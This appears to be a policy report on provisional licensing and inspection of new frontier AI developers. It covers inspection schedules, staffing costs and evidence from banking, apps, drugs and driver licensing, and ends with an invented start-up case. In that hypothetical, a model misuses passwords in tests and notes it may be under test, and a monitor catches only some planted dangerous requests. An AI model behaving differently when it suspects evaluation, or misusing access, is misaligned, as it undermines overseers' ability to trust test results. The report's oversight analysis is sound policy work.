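| Examinations after warning signs | A visit within two weeks of a late incident report, a failed security drill or the departure of the safety reviewer |
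| Notice of a change of plan | 30 days for changes the company can reverse; approval for those it can't |
| Standing access | Read-only access to test logs and incident records |
| Resident inspectors | Two at any company with a model near a danger threshold |

A growth trigger ties the timing of inspections to how fast a company grows. If each tripling of computing power triggers an inspection, a developer whose computing power grows fivefold each year, as it has for the largest training runs, gets a visit about every eight months. A developer whose computing power only doubles each year gets one every 19 months. A company that buys a second cluster gets a visit at once, without waiting for a scheduled inspection.

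The developer's plan should cover the changes that most affect its risks. The developer should need approval to publish a model's weights or to hand research to AI models; the latter has its own hold point in the sequence described earlier. It would only need to give notice of a new cloud provider or a new type of customer. It should also report at once if it falls far short of its funding plan, because a company running out of money may cut its security first.

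Congress's rule that silence means approval should apply only to changes a developer can undo, as with missed deadlines at hold points.

A regulator can size protection to a developer's planned growth, although nothing quite matches a bank's capital because no sum of money can absorb the loss of a stolen model. The winding-down deposit described earlier was $35 million for a start-up spending $700 million a year. If the same company planned to spend $2 billion in year three, the bank rule would set the deposit at $100 million from the beginning. Its security would also have to suit the most dangerous model in its three-year plan. That is a heavy demand on a newcomer, and it gives founders a reason to submit a modest plan. The growth trigger and the approval rule are partly meant to catch companies that submit such a plan and then expand beyond it.

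Standing access would reduce the need for visits. When the FMCSA tried auditing trucking companies remotely, each audit took a third less time. The agency did not allow remote audits of companies that carried passengers or hazardous materials, and an AI regulator should likewise inspect in person any developer with a dangerous model. Inspectors should read the logs on the developer's own systems, because if the regulator kept copies from every company, a single break-in could expose them all.

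Resident inspectors would hear things that visiting inspectors miss, but they may also come to like the people they inspect. The regulator could post them in pairs, move each one after two years, and replace them one at a time.

### What to look at on a first visit

Four inspectors might spend five days on the first visit: a security engineer, two specialists in testing models, and someone experienced in how organisations fail. The developer would know the date in advance, but not what the inspectors would ask.

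Inspectors could start with the model weights. The security engineer picks at random 20 occasions when someone copied a model and asks who approved each one. If 10 per cent of all copies lacked approval, the sample would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 2 per cent did, the chance would be 33 per cent, so a clean sample is fairly good evidence against frequent lapses but weak evidence against occasional ones. The engineer then names one saved checkpoint and asks the staff to find every copy of it.

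Next, the inspectors compare the bills for computing power with the company's list of training runs. They choose a result from the latest safety report and try to reproduce it from the raw logs. They also read some of the transcripts, because a summary may count a refusal as a success even though the model gave the dangerous answer two messages later.

Inspectors also search the engineers' internal messages for incidents missing from the official register. They interview the safety reviewer and several junior engineers without managers present, and ask each what they would do if they saw a model copying files it had no reason to access. If the answers all differ, the written procedure has little effect in practice.

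On the last day, the inspectors ask whoever is on call to stop a small training run, and they time how long it takes. They then tell the directors what they found and leave a short list of faults, with a date for fixing each one.

### How many inspectors five newcomers would need

An inspector might need a day of preparation and writing up for each day on site. A ten-day full examination by six people would then take 120 inspector-days, and the first visit would take 40. The other figures are guesses about a developer that is growing quickly.

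| Task in the first year | Inspector-days per developer | For five developers |
|---|---|---|
| First visit | 40 | 200 |
| Two full examinations | 240 | 1,200 |
| Three visits after growth or warning signs | 72 | 360 |
| Four changes of plan | 40 | 200 |
| Checks of logs and incident records, two days a week | 104 | 520 |
| Six hold-point reviews | 150 | 750 |
| Total | 646 | 3,230 |

If an inspector works 220 days a year, this work would take 15 people. Two resident inspectors at each company would add ten more, but they could take over the weekly checks, so the total would be about 23. The regulator would need another seven or eight people to inspect five established developers at half the intensity, without residents.

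Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, so 15 inspectors would be about a seventh of them and 23 nearly a quarter. It could supply that many inspectors, but only by giving up much of its present work, which is labour-intensive. In May 2026 a reporter watched four of its experts try to trick a single chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute would also need a legal right of entry, since it now works by agreement with the companies.

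The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is in a weaker position. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and considers that too little (IFP). If an inspector cost $300,000 a year with travel and equipment, 15 would cost $4.5 million, or 45 per cent of the $10 million, and 23 would cost $6.9 million. A pending bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Representative Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million.

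CAISI may also have to stop publishing its test findings. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that officials had told the center to do so. This would hurt new developers most, because published findings are one of the few ways they can learn what examiners look for.

Money would not solve the staffing problem quickly. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion structures and long security clearances that keep some experts away from classified work, particularly those who have not lived in Britain for long. As with safety reviewers, people from other fields could fill perhaps half the posts, because much of the work on a first visit requires skill in checking records and resistance to persuasion.

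The regulator should hire inspectors before statutory inspection deadlines take effect. In 2012 Congress shortened the deadlines for auditing new trucking and bus companies. When the new deadlines took effect, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration immediately had 18,398 overdue audits.

### Distraction and paperwork

If each inspector-day takes up half a day of the developer's staff time, the 646 days would use 323 working days a year, or the time of about one and a half full-time employees. That is 3.7 per cent of the staff at a 40-person company and less than 0.1 per cent at one with 2,000 people. If the regulator charged the five newcomers for its 15 inspectors, each would pay $900,000 a year, a trivial amount for a start-up spending $700 million.

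Inspections will burden a developer more by distracting its staff than by costing it money, because inspectors will all want to talk to the same few engineers, often in their busiest weeks. The regulator could combine examinations with hold-point reviews, which need much of the same evidence, and forbid its teams to ask for a document that another team already has. A small company with no model near a danger threshold should face almost none of these inspections.

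Inspections can also become mere checks of paperwork. The pass rate for new trucking companies rose from 68 per cent in 2011 to 82 per cent in 2015. The companies may have improved, or they may have learned what auditors wanted to see. An AI developer could prepare even more easily, because its own models can quickly write a polished access policy.

For this reason, inspectors should spend most of their time on site on things the company can't prepare, such as the random samples and the stopped training run. The regulator should also test its inspectors. With the consent of one director, it could hide an unapproved copy of a harmless model on the company's systems and see whether the next team finds it. If inspectors miss it at three companies out of five, a clean report from them is weak evidence that a company is complying.

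### When the early years should end

A fixed period suits a business that becomes more stable with age, but AI developers have not done so. If a developer's training runs grow fivefold each year, they will be 125 times as large after three years. About 80 per cent of all the computing it has done will have taken place in the last 12 months, so most of its experience will always be recent. If it then moved from six-monthly examinations to the 18-month interval that established banks can have, its training runs would grow by a factor of 11 between examinations, up from 2.2. The FDIC found that new banks often got into trouble by growing quickly, and a three-year limit would relax the inspection of an AI developer while it was still growing quickly.

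The regulator could end the period when growth slows instead. But an absolute test, such as less than a doubling in a year, might keep every successful newcomer under heavy inspection indefinitely, because the whole industry grows faster than that. It would be fairer to compare the newcomer with established developers. Heavier inspection would end once the company had:

- operated for at least two years since its first large training run;
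- passed two full examinations in a row with no serious fault outstanding;
- grown no faster than established developers for 12 months.

Suppose a newcomer starts with a tenth of the computing power of the largest developers. If its computing power grows tenfold a year while theirs grows fivefold, the ratio between them halves each year, and it catches up after about three years and four months. Its growth then slows to match theirs, and a year later it can leave stepped-up inspection. A company that stays at a tenth of their size could leave after two years and face only the routine inspections for a developer of that size.

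A company might hold back for a year to qualify for lighter inspection and then expand rapidly, so heavier inspection should resume if its growth again outpaces that of established developers. Slow growth in computing power also wouldn't prove that the risk had stopped growing, for the same reasons that a cap on computing power can fail. The visits triggered by warning signs and the hold points tied to what a model can do should therefore continue after the early years.

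## Have newcomer rules in other industries blocked entry or let weak firms through?

Researchers often can't measure the effect of newcomer rules because governments tend to apply a rule to everyone at once. For example, every new trucking company had to pass the same audit, so nobody could measure what the audit achieved. Researchers have still produced useful estimates for new banks, mobile apps, medicines and young drivers.

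### Why Americans stopped founding banks

Americans founded more than 130 banks a year on average between 1976 and 2009, but only four in total from 2010 to 2015, according to *Where Are All the New Banks* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014, updated 2016), a paper by two Federal Reserve economists. Regulation and low interest rates may both have contributed to the drop. In August 2009 the FDIC extended the period in which it treats new banks more strictly to seven years, and in July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, a sweeping set of financial rules. Interest rates had also fallen almost to zero, which is particularly hard on new banks because they have no older loans still earning higher rates.

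To separate these causes, Adams and Gramlich used records from about 3,100 counties to estimate how the number of new banks depended on interest rates, population, income and similar conditions. They added a variable for the years from 2010 onwards to capture whatever else changed after the crisis. Under 2013 economic conditions but without the post-2010 effect, their model predicts 34 new banks a year, down from 136 in 2006, a fall of 75 per cent. Under 2006 economic conditions with the post-2010 effect, it predicts about nine, a fall of 94 per cent. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because either cause alone could have deterred the same founder.

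The study's weak point is its switch, which combines the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act and the FDIC's seven-year rule with those of investors' memories of the crisis and any effect of near-zero interest rates that the model misses. Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from none of the decline to 93 per cent of it. Their study shows that a weak economy was enough to stop most founders, but not whether the new rules would have stopped them on their own.

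McCord, Prescott and Sablik (2015), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, pointed out in *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession* that the model, taken literally, predicts almost no new banks even if the economy recovered completely. They added that small banks had earned about as little from interest after the 2001 recession as after the Great Recession, and less after the recession of 1981–82, yet people had kept founding banks. They suggested testing whether low interest rates were to blame by seeing if founders returned once rates rose.

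The Federal Reserve raised its main rate above 5 per cent in 2023, and small banks' income rose markedly, but only nine new banks opened that year. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, report that fewer than seven banks opened a year on average from 2010 to 2024, compared with 185 a year from 1960 to 2006.

The FDIC had already cut its stricter period back to three years in April 2016. None of these studies measures the effect of that cut separately, but any effect was too small to bring back more than a handful of founders. Chessen had expected a small effect. In *The Welcome Sign Is Up for De Novos* (Chessen, 2016), published that June in the American Bankers Association's journal, he welcomed the change but said that a new bank still needed at least $15 million in capital, many times what successful banks had once started with.

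Two other facts suggest that the longer probation was a minor cause. The seven-year rule covered only the state-chartered banks that the FDIC supervises directly, so founders who disliked it could have applied for a national charter instead, but almost none did. Existing banks, which were not subject to any newcomer rule, also expanded into new areas much less during the same years. Neither fact rules out regulation in general as a cause. The organisers of the only bank founded in 2013, which serves an Amish community in Pennsylvania, said that applying had taken much longer than it used to.

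*The Impact of the Dodd–Frank Act on Small U.S. Banks*, published in the Journal of Money, Credit and Banking, simulates how small banks choose their loans with and without the new rules, and attributes about 70 per cent of the collapse in entry to heavier regulation. The estimate depends on the simulation's assumptions about how banks respond to costs. In the simulation, tighter capital rules made banks safer, but higher compliance costs gave them a reason to make riskier loans, and the combination increased failures in the short run. If that is right, badly designed rules can both block entry and weaken the firms that do get in.

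Compliance costs are hardest on small banks because many of these costs don't depend on a bank's size. *The Dodd-Frank Act and Small Bank Creation* (Ruhl, 2019) gives the example of hiring one more full-time employee to handle the rules, which matters far more to a bank with ten staff than to one with ten thousand.

Jones and colleagues think technology did more to reduce the number of new banks than either regulation or the economy. A large bank with a good app can serve a town where it has no branch, which leaves fewer gaps for a new bank to fill. Their model fits 64 yearly totals with eight variables, several of which have moved in one direction for decades, so it can't separate the causes very reliably. Their estimates for deregulation also differ. Substantially cutting both opening capital and general regulation adds 13 new banks a year in one passage and five or six in another, both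 very small compared with 185.

### How often new banks fail

The FDIC had a good reason for the longer probation. *The Entry, Performance, and Risk Profile of De Novo Banks* (Lee and Yom, 2016) followed the 1,042 community banks that opened in the United States between 2000 and 2008. By September 2014, 12.8 per cent of them (133 banks) had failed, compared with 4.9 per cent of small established banks.

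Location may explain part of the gap. Founders favoured places with booming property markets, and Georgia alone had 112 of the new banks and 42 of the failures. Without Georgia, the failure rate for new banks drops to 9.8 per cent, still twice the rate for established ones. The new banks were also young when the worst financial crisis in decades hit. Lee and Yom cite earlier research in which new banks that opened well before a downturn failed about as often as established ones.

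The timing of the failures is more troubling for any probationary scheme. The banks that failed were on average a little over seven years old, and their finances began to deteriorate about three years before they failed. A typical failing bank would therefore have shown clear signs of trouble at about four and a quarter years old, more than a year after a three-year probation had ended. Five years before they failed, these banks had higher median earnings than banks that survived or merged, so an examiner who judged new banks by their results might have rated the future failures highest.

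The new banks' activities would have been a better guide to their risk than their age. Those that failed had lent heavily for construction and relied more on deposits bought through brokers, which can be withdrawn quickly. FDIC's *De Novo Banks* (2016) reports that many of the failures came in years four to seven, and cites the industry's recovery and better supervision as the reasons for returning to the three-year period for new banks.

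The 133 new banks that failed were fairly cheap for the insurance fund, costing it an estimated $8.9 billion, or about $67 million each. New banks made up 27 per cent of all bank failures from 2008 to 2015 but only 14.3 per cent of the cost, and one large bank, IndyMac, cost more than all 133 combined. Another 634 new banks were still in business in September 2015, with $214 billion in loans. On these figures, lax approval was worth considering as a way to get a livelier banking industry.

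### A privacy law and the apps that never appeared

A rule can block entry without singling out newcomers or requiring a licence. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applies to companies of all sizes that handle Europeans' personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent.

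The apps that left had few users. The loss of new apps matters more, because developers apparently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the law deterred successful apps along with weak ones. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, almost as much as entry overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers lose about a third of the value they get from apps. New apps did become somewhat less intrusive. The share asking for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, fell from about 50 to 44 per cent, though it had been falling already.

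The study has no proper control group, because the law affected developers all over the world. In the year after the law took effect, 42 per cent of apps from European developers disappeared, but so did between 38 and 50 per cent of apps from Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan. The law may have driven out apps far beyond Europe, or something else may have been removing apps everywhere. Critics attribute the losses to Google, which they say began a large purge of outdated apps in December 2017.

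Janßen and colleagues reply that Google's crackdowns came well before or well after the law. They also found that the number of new apps fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google does not control. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the law and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The evidence that the law reduced entry is therefore stronger than the evidence that it caused the mass disappearance of old apps. The 47 per cent figure is best read as an upper estimate, since other changes in the app business may have contributed.

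### Drugs approved before the evidence is complete

American drug regulation has the longest record of approvals that depend on later proof. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted *accelerated approval* to drugs for serious illnesses on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better. Accelerated approval helped patients with some forms of leukaemia get imatinib, a highly effective drug, in 2001. But the approval has no expiry date, so a company whose trial is late can keep selling the drug.

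*Delays in Confirmatory Trials* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. The count leaves out trials that finished late, so it understates how often companies missed their dates.

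The FDA has given some cancer drugs full approval without a confirmatory trial showing that they helped patients live longer or better. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 accelerated approvals for more than five years. Only 20, or 43 per cent, had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial. The FDA had converted 29 to full approval, so at least nine became permanent without that evidence. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still waiting. The missing evidence doesn't prove that a drug is useless, because some trials measured only whether the cancer had stopped growing. Cancer drugs may also not be typical of other drugs given accelerated approval.

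Drugs that were later withdrawn had been on sale for years, though in the same study the time between approval and withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over about a decade. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, took longer to withdraw. The FDA approved it in 2011, and a large trial found in 2019 that it did not work. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but the manufacturer contested this, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023, 12 years after its approval and about four years after the trial result.

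Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, while the company still has a strong reason to recruit patients quickly. Companies must report progress every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. Withdrawals were already speeding up before the reform, so the reform's effect will be hard to measure.

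Accelerated approval is a clear case of lax approval, but the early decisions did less harm than the slow follow-up. The FDA knew that some of these drugs would fail, but it had no quick way to act when they did, and the companies had little reason to hurry to produce results that might end their sales. Other regulators have probably let provisional licences run for decades for similar reasons.

### Graduated licences for young drivers

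Graduated driver licensing is the best-measured staged licence, because American states introduced it at different times and in different forms. *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) compared states from 1986 to 2007. The table shows fatal crashes in states that limited both night driving and passengers, compared with states with none of the main restrictions.

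| Age of driver | Average fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year | Change under the stricter programmes | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | −26% | −35% to −16% |
| 17 | 36.9 | −9% | −17% to +1% |
| 18 | 46.2 | +12% | +1% to +23% |
| 19 | 44.0 | +5% | −2% to +13% |
| 16 to 19 | | −3% | −8% to +3% |

Sixteen-year-olds had far fewer fatal crashes, but 18-year-olds had more. At the average rates in the table, this amounts to about 7.3 fewer fatal crashes per 100,000 people at 16 and about 5.5 more at 18, so the increase at 18 offsets roughly three-quarters of the reduction at 16. For all four ages together, the estimated effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

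Several explanations are possible. Some teenagers may have waited until 18, when the restrictions end in most states, to avoid them, and then started driving with no experience. Others may have driven less under the rules and reached 18 with less practice, especially at night. States with stricter programmes may also have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for.

Later studies confirm the benefit at 16 but leave the harm at 18 uncertain. Zhu and colleagues (2013) pooled earlier studies and found that graduated licensing reduced crashes by 22 per cent at 16 and by 6 per cent at 17, with no effect at 18. Their figures include crashes of all severities, so fatal crashes at 18 could still have risen. New Jersey applies its programme to new drivers up to 21, which makes the restrictions harder to avoid by waiting to get a licence. Williams and colleagues (2010) found that crash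 rates there fell at 17 and 18. This evidence comes from one state, but it suggests that restrictions should depend on inexperience rather than age.

### The FDA's trusted software companies

Accelerated approval and graduated licensing start by treating newcomers cautiously. In 2017 the FDA tried the opposite approach with medical software companies. Under its Software Precertification pilot, it would assess a company's organisation, including its attention to patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity. A company that did well could then expect a lighter review of each product, and the FDA would monitor how the software performed in use. This was meant to save time, since developers may update software every few weeks and an ordinary review can take months.

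The FDA chose nine companies for the pilot, including Apple, Samsung, Roche, Johnson & Johnson and smaller firms such as Pear Therapeutics, which made apps to treat addiction. In September 2022 the agency ended the pilot and reported that the approach was not practical under its existing legal powers. A permanent scheme would need an act of Congress, because the law required the FDA to review devices and did not let it replace part of that review with a judgement about the company. The agency also had few suitable products to test the idea on, and could not require the companies to supply all the information it wanted.

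The FDA pilot showed that a regulator needs a clear legal basis before it can relax its rules for a company it trusts. It did not show whether good organisations make safe software, because it did not compare harm from products given light and full reviews, and nine companies would have been too few for that comparison. Pear Therapeutics, which the FDA had picked as a promising candidate for lighter review, went bankrupt in April 2023, seven months after the pilot ended. The cause was financial rather than a safety problem, but patients still faced losing a treatment.

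### What carries over to AI

Lee and Yom could compare failure rates because more than a thousand banks had opened in nine years, but an AI regulator would never have that many newcomers to study. Suppose it licensed ten in that time. If each had the same 12.8 per cent chance of failing as a new bank, the chance of seeing no failures would be 25 per cent. If each had the 4.9 per cent chance of an established bank, it would be 61 per cent. The regulator could therefore learn little from nine years without a failure about whether its newcomers were as safe as established developers.

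Licensing new banks could make sense even though one in eight failed, because each failure did limited damage. If 87 per cent of newcomers turn out well, licensing all of them does more good than harm as long as a failure does less than about seven times as much harm as a success does good. In the example at the start of this report, a bad AI developer did 50 times as much harm as a good one did good. At that ratio, licensing either the new banks or the established ones, 95 per cent of which avoided failure, would have done more harm than good. IndyMac's losses also show the danger of judging a scheme by its average failure. The harm from frontier AI could be concentrated in one or two cases, and a scheme might look successful for years before the first of them.

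The evidence on costs applies only partly to frontier AI. A fixed compliance cost that deters a small bank or an app developer would be minor for a company that needs billions to compete. For the start-up in the earlier examples, safety reviewers and inspectors would cost about $3.9 million a year, but a three-month delay would cost about 45 times as much. The bank and app studies mainly measure the burden of following rules, so they probably overstate how much AI paperwork would block entry and provide little evidence about the effect of waiting.

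The app study's finding that success is hard to predict is more relevant. Few people would have picked the leading AI developers of 2026 from a 2016 list of start-ups. If officials and investors can't predict which newcomers will do well, a rule that halves the number of newcomers will probably remove good ones along with bad. With only a few entrants in a decade, one wrongly blocked company might have become the main competitor to the established developers.

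The finding that seems to apply best to AI developers is about when problems appear. Banks that later failed looked healthy during their first three years, and some of the danger for young drivers may have moved to the age when the restrictions end. Xinja ran into trouble only after Australia lifted the limits on its licence. Each case has other possible explanations, but all three are consistent with the same problem, that a restricted newcomer does not face the situations in which it is most likely to fail. The bank figures suggest that the regulator should pay more attention to what a company is doing than to its results so far.

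An AI developer couldn't avoid newcomer rules by waiting, as a teenage driver can by turning 18, but it could buy a firm that already has a full licence or train its model in a country that requires none. Both routes are expensive, but a newcomer with billions of dollars could afford them more easily than a new bank could.

### Does licensing protect established companies?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps rivals out. Established companies help to write the rules, which then resemble what they already do. Their lawyers know the officials, some of whom hope to work for the companies later. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed to a Senate committee that a new agency license the most capable AI models. This increased suspicion that AI companies wanted regulation for the same reason, because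 OpenAI would have been among the companies best placed to get a licence.

This criticism applies to a probationary scheme because its extra conditions fall only on newcomers. Established developers would also supply much of the evidence about what counts as normal, such as how many incidents a careful company reports. They could push for standards that they already meet but a newcomer could not meet.

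Licensing may benefit established companies, but the strongest reply to this objection is that newcomers could be worse off without it. Because outsiders would bear most of the harm from a dangerous model, neither its developer nor its customers have enough reason to prevent that harm. Governments that see such a danger will probably act. Without a published scheme, they may act as the American government did in 2026, through private requests and emergency orders, which favours companies with contacts even more. Under a provisional licence with fixed criteria and deadlines, a newcomer at least knows what it has to do.

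The bank studies are the most direct evidence on this dispute, and they partly support each side. The estimate that regulation caused 70 per cent of the fall in new banks fits Stigler's argument, although it concerns rules for all banks rather than rules for newcomers. The weak response to the shorter probation after 2016 suggests that a newcomer rule can matter less than the economics of the business. This may be even more true of frontier AI, where the price of chips already keeps out nearly everyone, though the risk of being refused a licence could still deter investors.

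The software pilot is stronger evidence for the critics. A regulator that relaxes its reviews for organisations it trusts will tend to trust those with a long record, and most of the best-known companies in the FDA's group were already very large. Accelerated approval and graduated licensing offer little evidence on whether such rules protect incumbents, since large and small drug companies can use the same route and young drivers don't compete with older ones. The app study weakens the idea that avoiding licences is enough to protect newcomers. The GDPR required no permission to launch an app and applied the same basic duties to everyone, yet the number of new apps still appears to have fallen sharply.

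## How would the options work together for one new developer?

A newcomer would face all these conditions at once, and some of them interfere with each other. Larkfield, an invented company, has 150 staff, $4 billion from investors and no earlier frontier model. Project Prometheus, a real start-up of about this size that Jeff Bezos co-founded in November 2025, launched with $6.2 billion and soon had about 120 employees. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million, so Larkfield could pay for eight such runs if it spent money on nothing else.

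### Twenty-four months in outline

The events and figures are invented, and most of the time limits are those suggested earlier. Larkfield applies in month 0. Its 18-month provisional licence starts with its first large training run, in month 6.

| Stage | What Larkfield may do | What it must show | Who checks | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent authorisation, month 3 | Hire, order chips, train small harmless models | Security design, budget, candidates for safety posts | Licensing staff | 90 days |
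| First large run, months 6–10 | Train one model with up to 10^26 FLOP | Filled safety posts, a rehearsal, a forecast of the model's abilities, $80 million set aside for closing down | Inspectors, after a visit | 60 days, plus 5 working days at a checkpoint |
| Internal use, from month 11 | Let 12 staff use the model, then everyone | Tests of whether it misuses its access | Testing specialists | 30 days |
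| Limited release, from month 16 | Serve 200,000 uses a week | Safeguards that withstand outside attack, a withdrawal drill | An independent evaluator, then the regulator | 30 days |
| Higher cap, from month 17 | Serve up to 800,000 uses a week | Uses without a serious failure, a tested monitor | The company's assigned inspector | 10 working days |
| Second large run, from month 17 | Train with up to 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Three more safety reviewers, security for a larger cluster | Inspectors | 60 days |
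| General release, month 20 | Sell hosted access to anyone | The equivalent of 3 million clean uses | The regulator | 30 days |
| Full licence, application in month 22 | Operate without an end date | Its whole record since month 6 | Officials who did not grant the first licence | 4 months |

### Month 6: Larkfield passes a hold point

Larkfield has no model to test yet, so the regulator has to judge the company from the documents and interviews. It puts the chance that Larkfield is fit at 85 per cent, below the 91 per cent or so that a restricted licence needed in the earlier example.

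Inspectors then spend a week at Larkfield. Larkfield's staff stop a rehearsal run within 11 minutes of an unannounced alarm. They find every copy of a saved checkpoint except one, which a contractor had left on a test server. The regulator thinks that 90 per cent of fit companies and 40 per cent of unfit ones would do at least this well. That raises its estimate of the probability that Larkfield is fit to 0.765/(0.765 + 0.06), or about 93 per cent. It releases the hold once Larkfield has deleted the stray copy and cut off the contractor's access.

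Those pass rates are judgements, because nobody can measure them for AI companies, but Larkfield can challenge them if the regulator writes them down. Inspection usually looks like a burden on newcomers, but here it allows one to enter, because the regulator would have had to refuse Larkfield if it had only the documents.

### Month 11: Larkfield fails a hold point

Larkfield trains its model on 25,000 chips in just under four months and asks to give all 150 staff access to it. The release criterion, fixed before the run, is 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of tasks involve the model misusing passwords it finds.

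The model misuses a password once in 500 trials. This puts the failure rate below about 0.95 per cent, which is a pass. But Larkfield's head of safety review has read the model's written reasoning and found that in 450 of the trials the model wrote that it might be in a test. The one failure came in the other 50 trials, which on their own show only that the rate is below about 9 per cent.

Larkfield's managers reasonably argue that one failure could be a fluke, and that a model which mentions a test doesn't necessarily behave better because of it. The regulator can't tell whether this failure was a fluke or whether noticing the test changed the model's behaviour. Because the burden of proof is on Larkfield, the regulator keeps the hold point closed.

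It does allow a smaller step, which is to give 12 people access, without any connection to the training code. If the true failure rate is 2 per cent and each employee gives the model five tasks a day, 150 people would see 15 failures a day among 750 tasks, while 12 people would see about one among 60. Three reviewers can read 60 sessions a day.

The regulator also tells Larkfield that about 300 clean trials in which the model shows no suspicion of being tested would change its mind. Only one trial in ten qualified under the old test, so reaching that number would take 3,000 trials. Larkfield instead builds new tests from the 12 users' real work. The model shows suspicion in only half of these, so 600 are enough. After some retraining, the model passes in month 13.

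If the first reading was right, the regulator delayed a sound model for two months, at a cost of about $50 million a month in chips and salaries. This delay is blocked entry on a small scale, and it will happen fairly often if the regulator stops developers at hold points when results are ambiguous.

### Month 17: Larkfield asks for more users

Six weeks into its limited release, Larkfield's model has been used 1.2 million times, and the company has found no serious failures. A large software company wants to build the model into its products, so Larkfield asks to expand from 200,000 uses a week to 4 million.

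The assigned inspector has planted dangerous requests among the real ones, and Larkfield's monitor caught 70 per cent of those planted. If it catches real failures at the same rate, the 1.2 million uses provide only as much evidence as 840,000 uses with a perfect monitor. The failure rate could then be as high as one in 280,000 uses, or about 14 serious failures a week at the level of use Larkfield wants.

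The inspector refuses the jump but approves 400,000 uses a week for three weeks, then 800,000 a week for three more. Neither stage allows more uses than all earlier stages combined. Larkfield can move from the first to the second without further permission unless something goes wrong. By the twelfth week it will have served 4.8 million uses, equivalent to 3.4 million with a perfect monitor, and can apply for general release. The software company won't wait and signs with an established developer.

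### Where the conditions interfere

At a flat 200,000 uses a week, Larkfield would have needed 21 weeks to collect the same evidence and would have finished in month 21, a month after the original date for its full-licence application. A regulator that sets a much lower cap and still demands millions of clean uses has in effect refused general release, perhaps without realising it. Better safety staff can reduce some of the delay. If they had improved the monitor from 70 to 90 per cent, Larkfield would have needed 17 weeks instead of 21.

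The regulator was also late. It lost two examiners and decided on limited release in month 16 instead of month 14. If the licence clock had kept running, Larkfield would have had to apply for its full licence in month 20, just as it got permission for general release, and would have had nothing to report about ordinary customers. The law should therefore stop the clock whenever the regulator misses a deadline, which moves Larkfield's application to month 22 and the end of its licence to month 26. The two months Larkfield spent on its retest should still count towards the licence period, or companies would gain time by submitting weak evidence.

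Larkfield caused its other delay itself. It ordered 50,000 more chips for month 15, when it expected to employ 250 people and start a second model. It would then need six reviewers, by the workload estimate used earlier, but it had three and didn't fill the other three posts until month 17. The new chips cost about $73 million a month. Larkfield could not use them for a large run, and the deployment cap kept it from using many of them to serve customers. Hiring the three reviewers five months early would have cost about $1.25 million. The regulator could prevent this by asking for the staffing plan when a company orders chips, because by delivery it is too late to hire reviewers in time.

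The second run finishes around month 21. When Larkfield applies for its full licence in month 22, most of its record concerns a model it is about to replace with one trained on three times the computing power. The full licence should therefore cover the company and the first model, and the second model should remain subject to its own hold points.

By month 24 Larkfield has spent about $1.7 billion, so the licence has not bankrupted it. It has one model on general sale, another in testing, and an application that the regulator must decide by month 26.

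### Three different newcomers

If veterans of an established developer had founded Larkfield, the regulator could loosen the conditions that test its people. It might shorten the rehearsal and accept the founders' past work as evidence that they can run a large project. It should not relax its security checks, because the cluster, the access rules and the on-call rota would all be new. The easier terms should also be tied to named people and lapse if, say, a third of them leave.

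A lab that wants to publish its weights needs different evidence, because millions of uses without incident mainly show that the safeguards work, and anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. The regulator could give outside testers compute equal to 1 per cent of what the original training used, worth about $1.4 million for Larkfield's first model, and ask them to make the model as dangerous as they can. The ban on publication stays unless the model remains well below every danger threshold. If it does, the lab can publish the weights and the regulator can lift the deployment cap, which would no longer serve a purpose.

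If the developer has a very large parent, conditions about money matter less. A guarantee from the parent could replace the deposit, and a late decision is unlikely to close the company. Limits on growth should be tighter, because the parent can supply money and customers very quickly. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing, the company's AI business made $7.7 billion of capital investments in the first three months of 2026, nearly twice what Larkfield raised in total. The caps should therefore count chips and users across the whole group, and the head of safety review should have access to the parent's board, which could overrule the subsidiary.

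### xAI, with hindsight

xAI, which Elon Musk and 11 researchers founded in March 2023, is probably the best real case for testing the package. No such licence existed, so the comparison is entirely in hindsight. xAI might have acted differently under a licence, and it is easy to design conditions for problems that have already happened.

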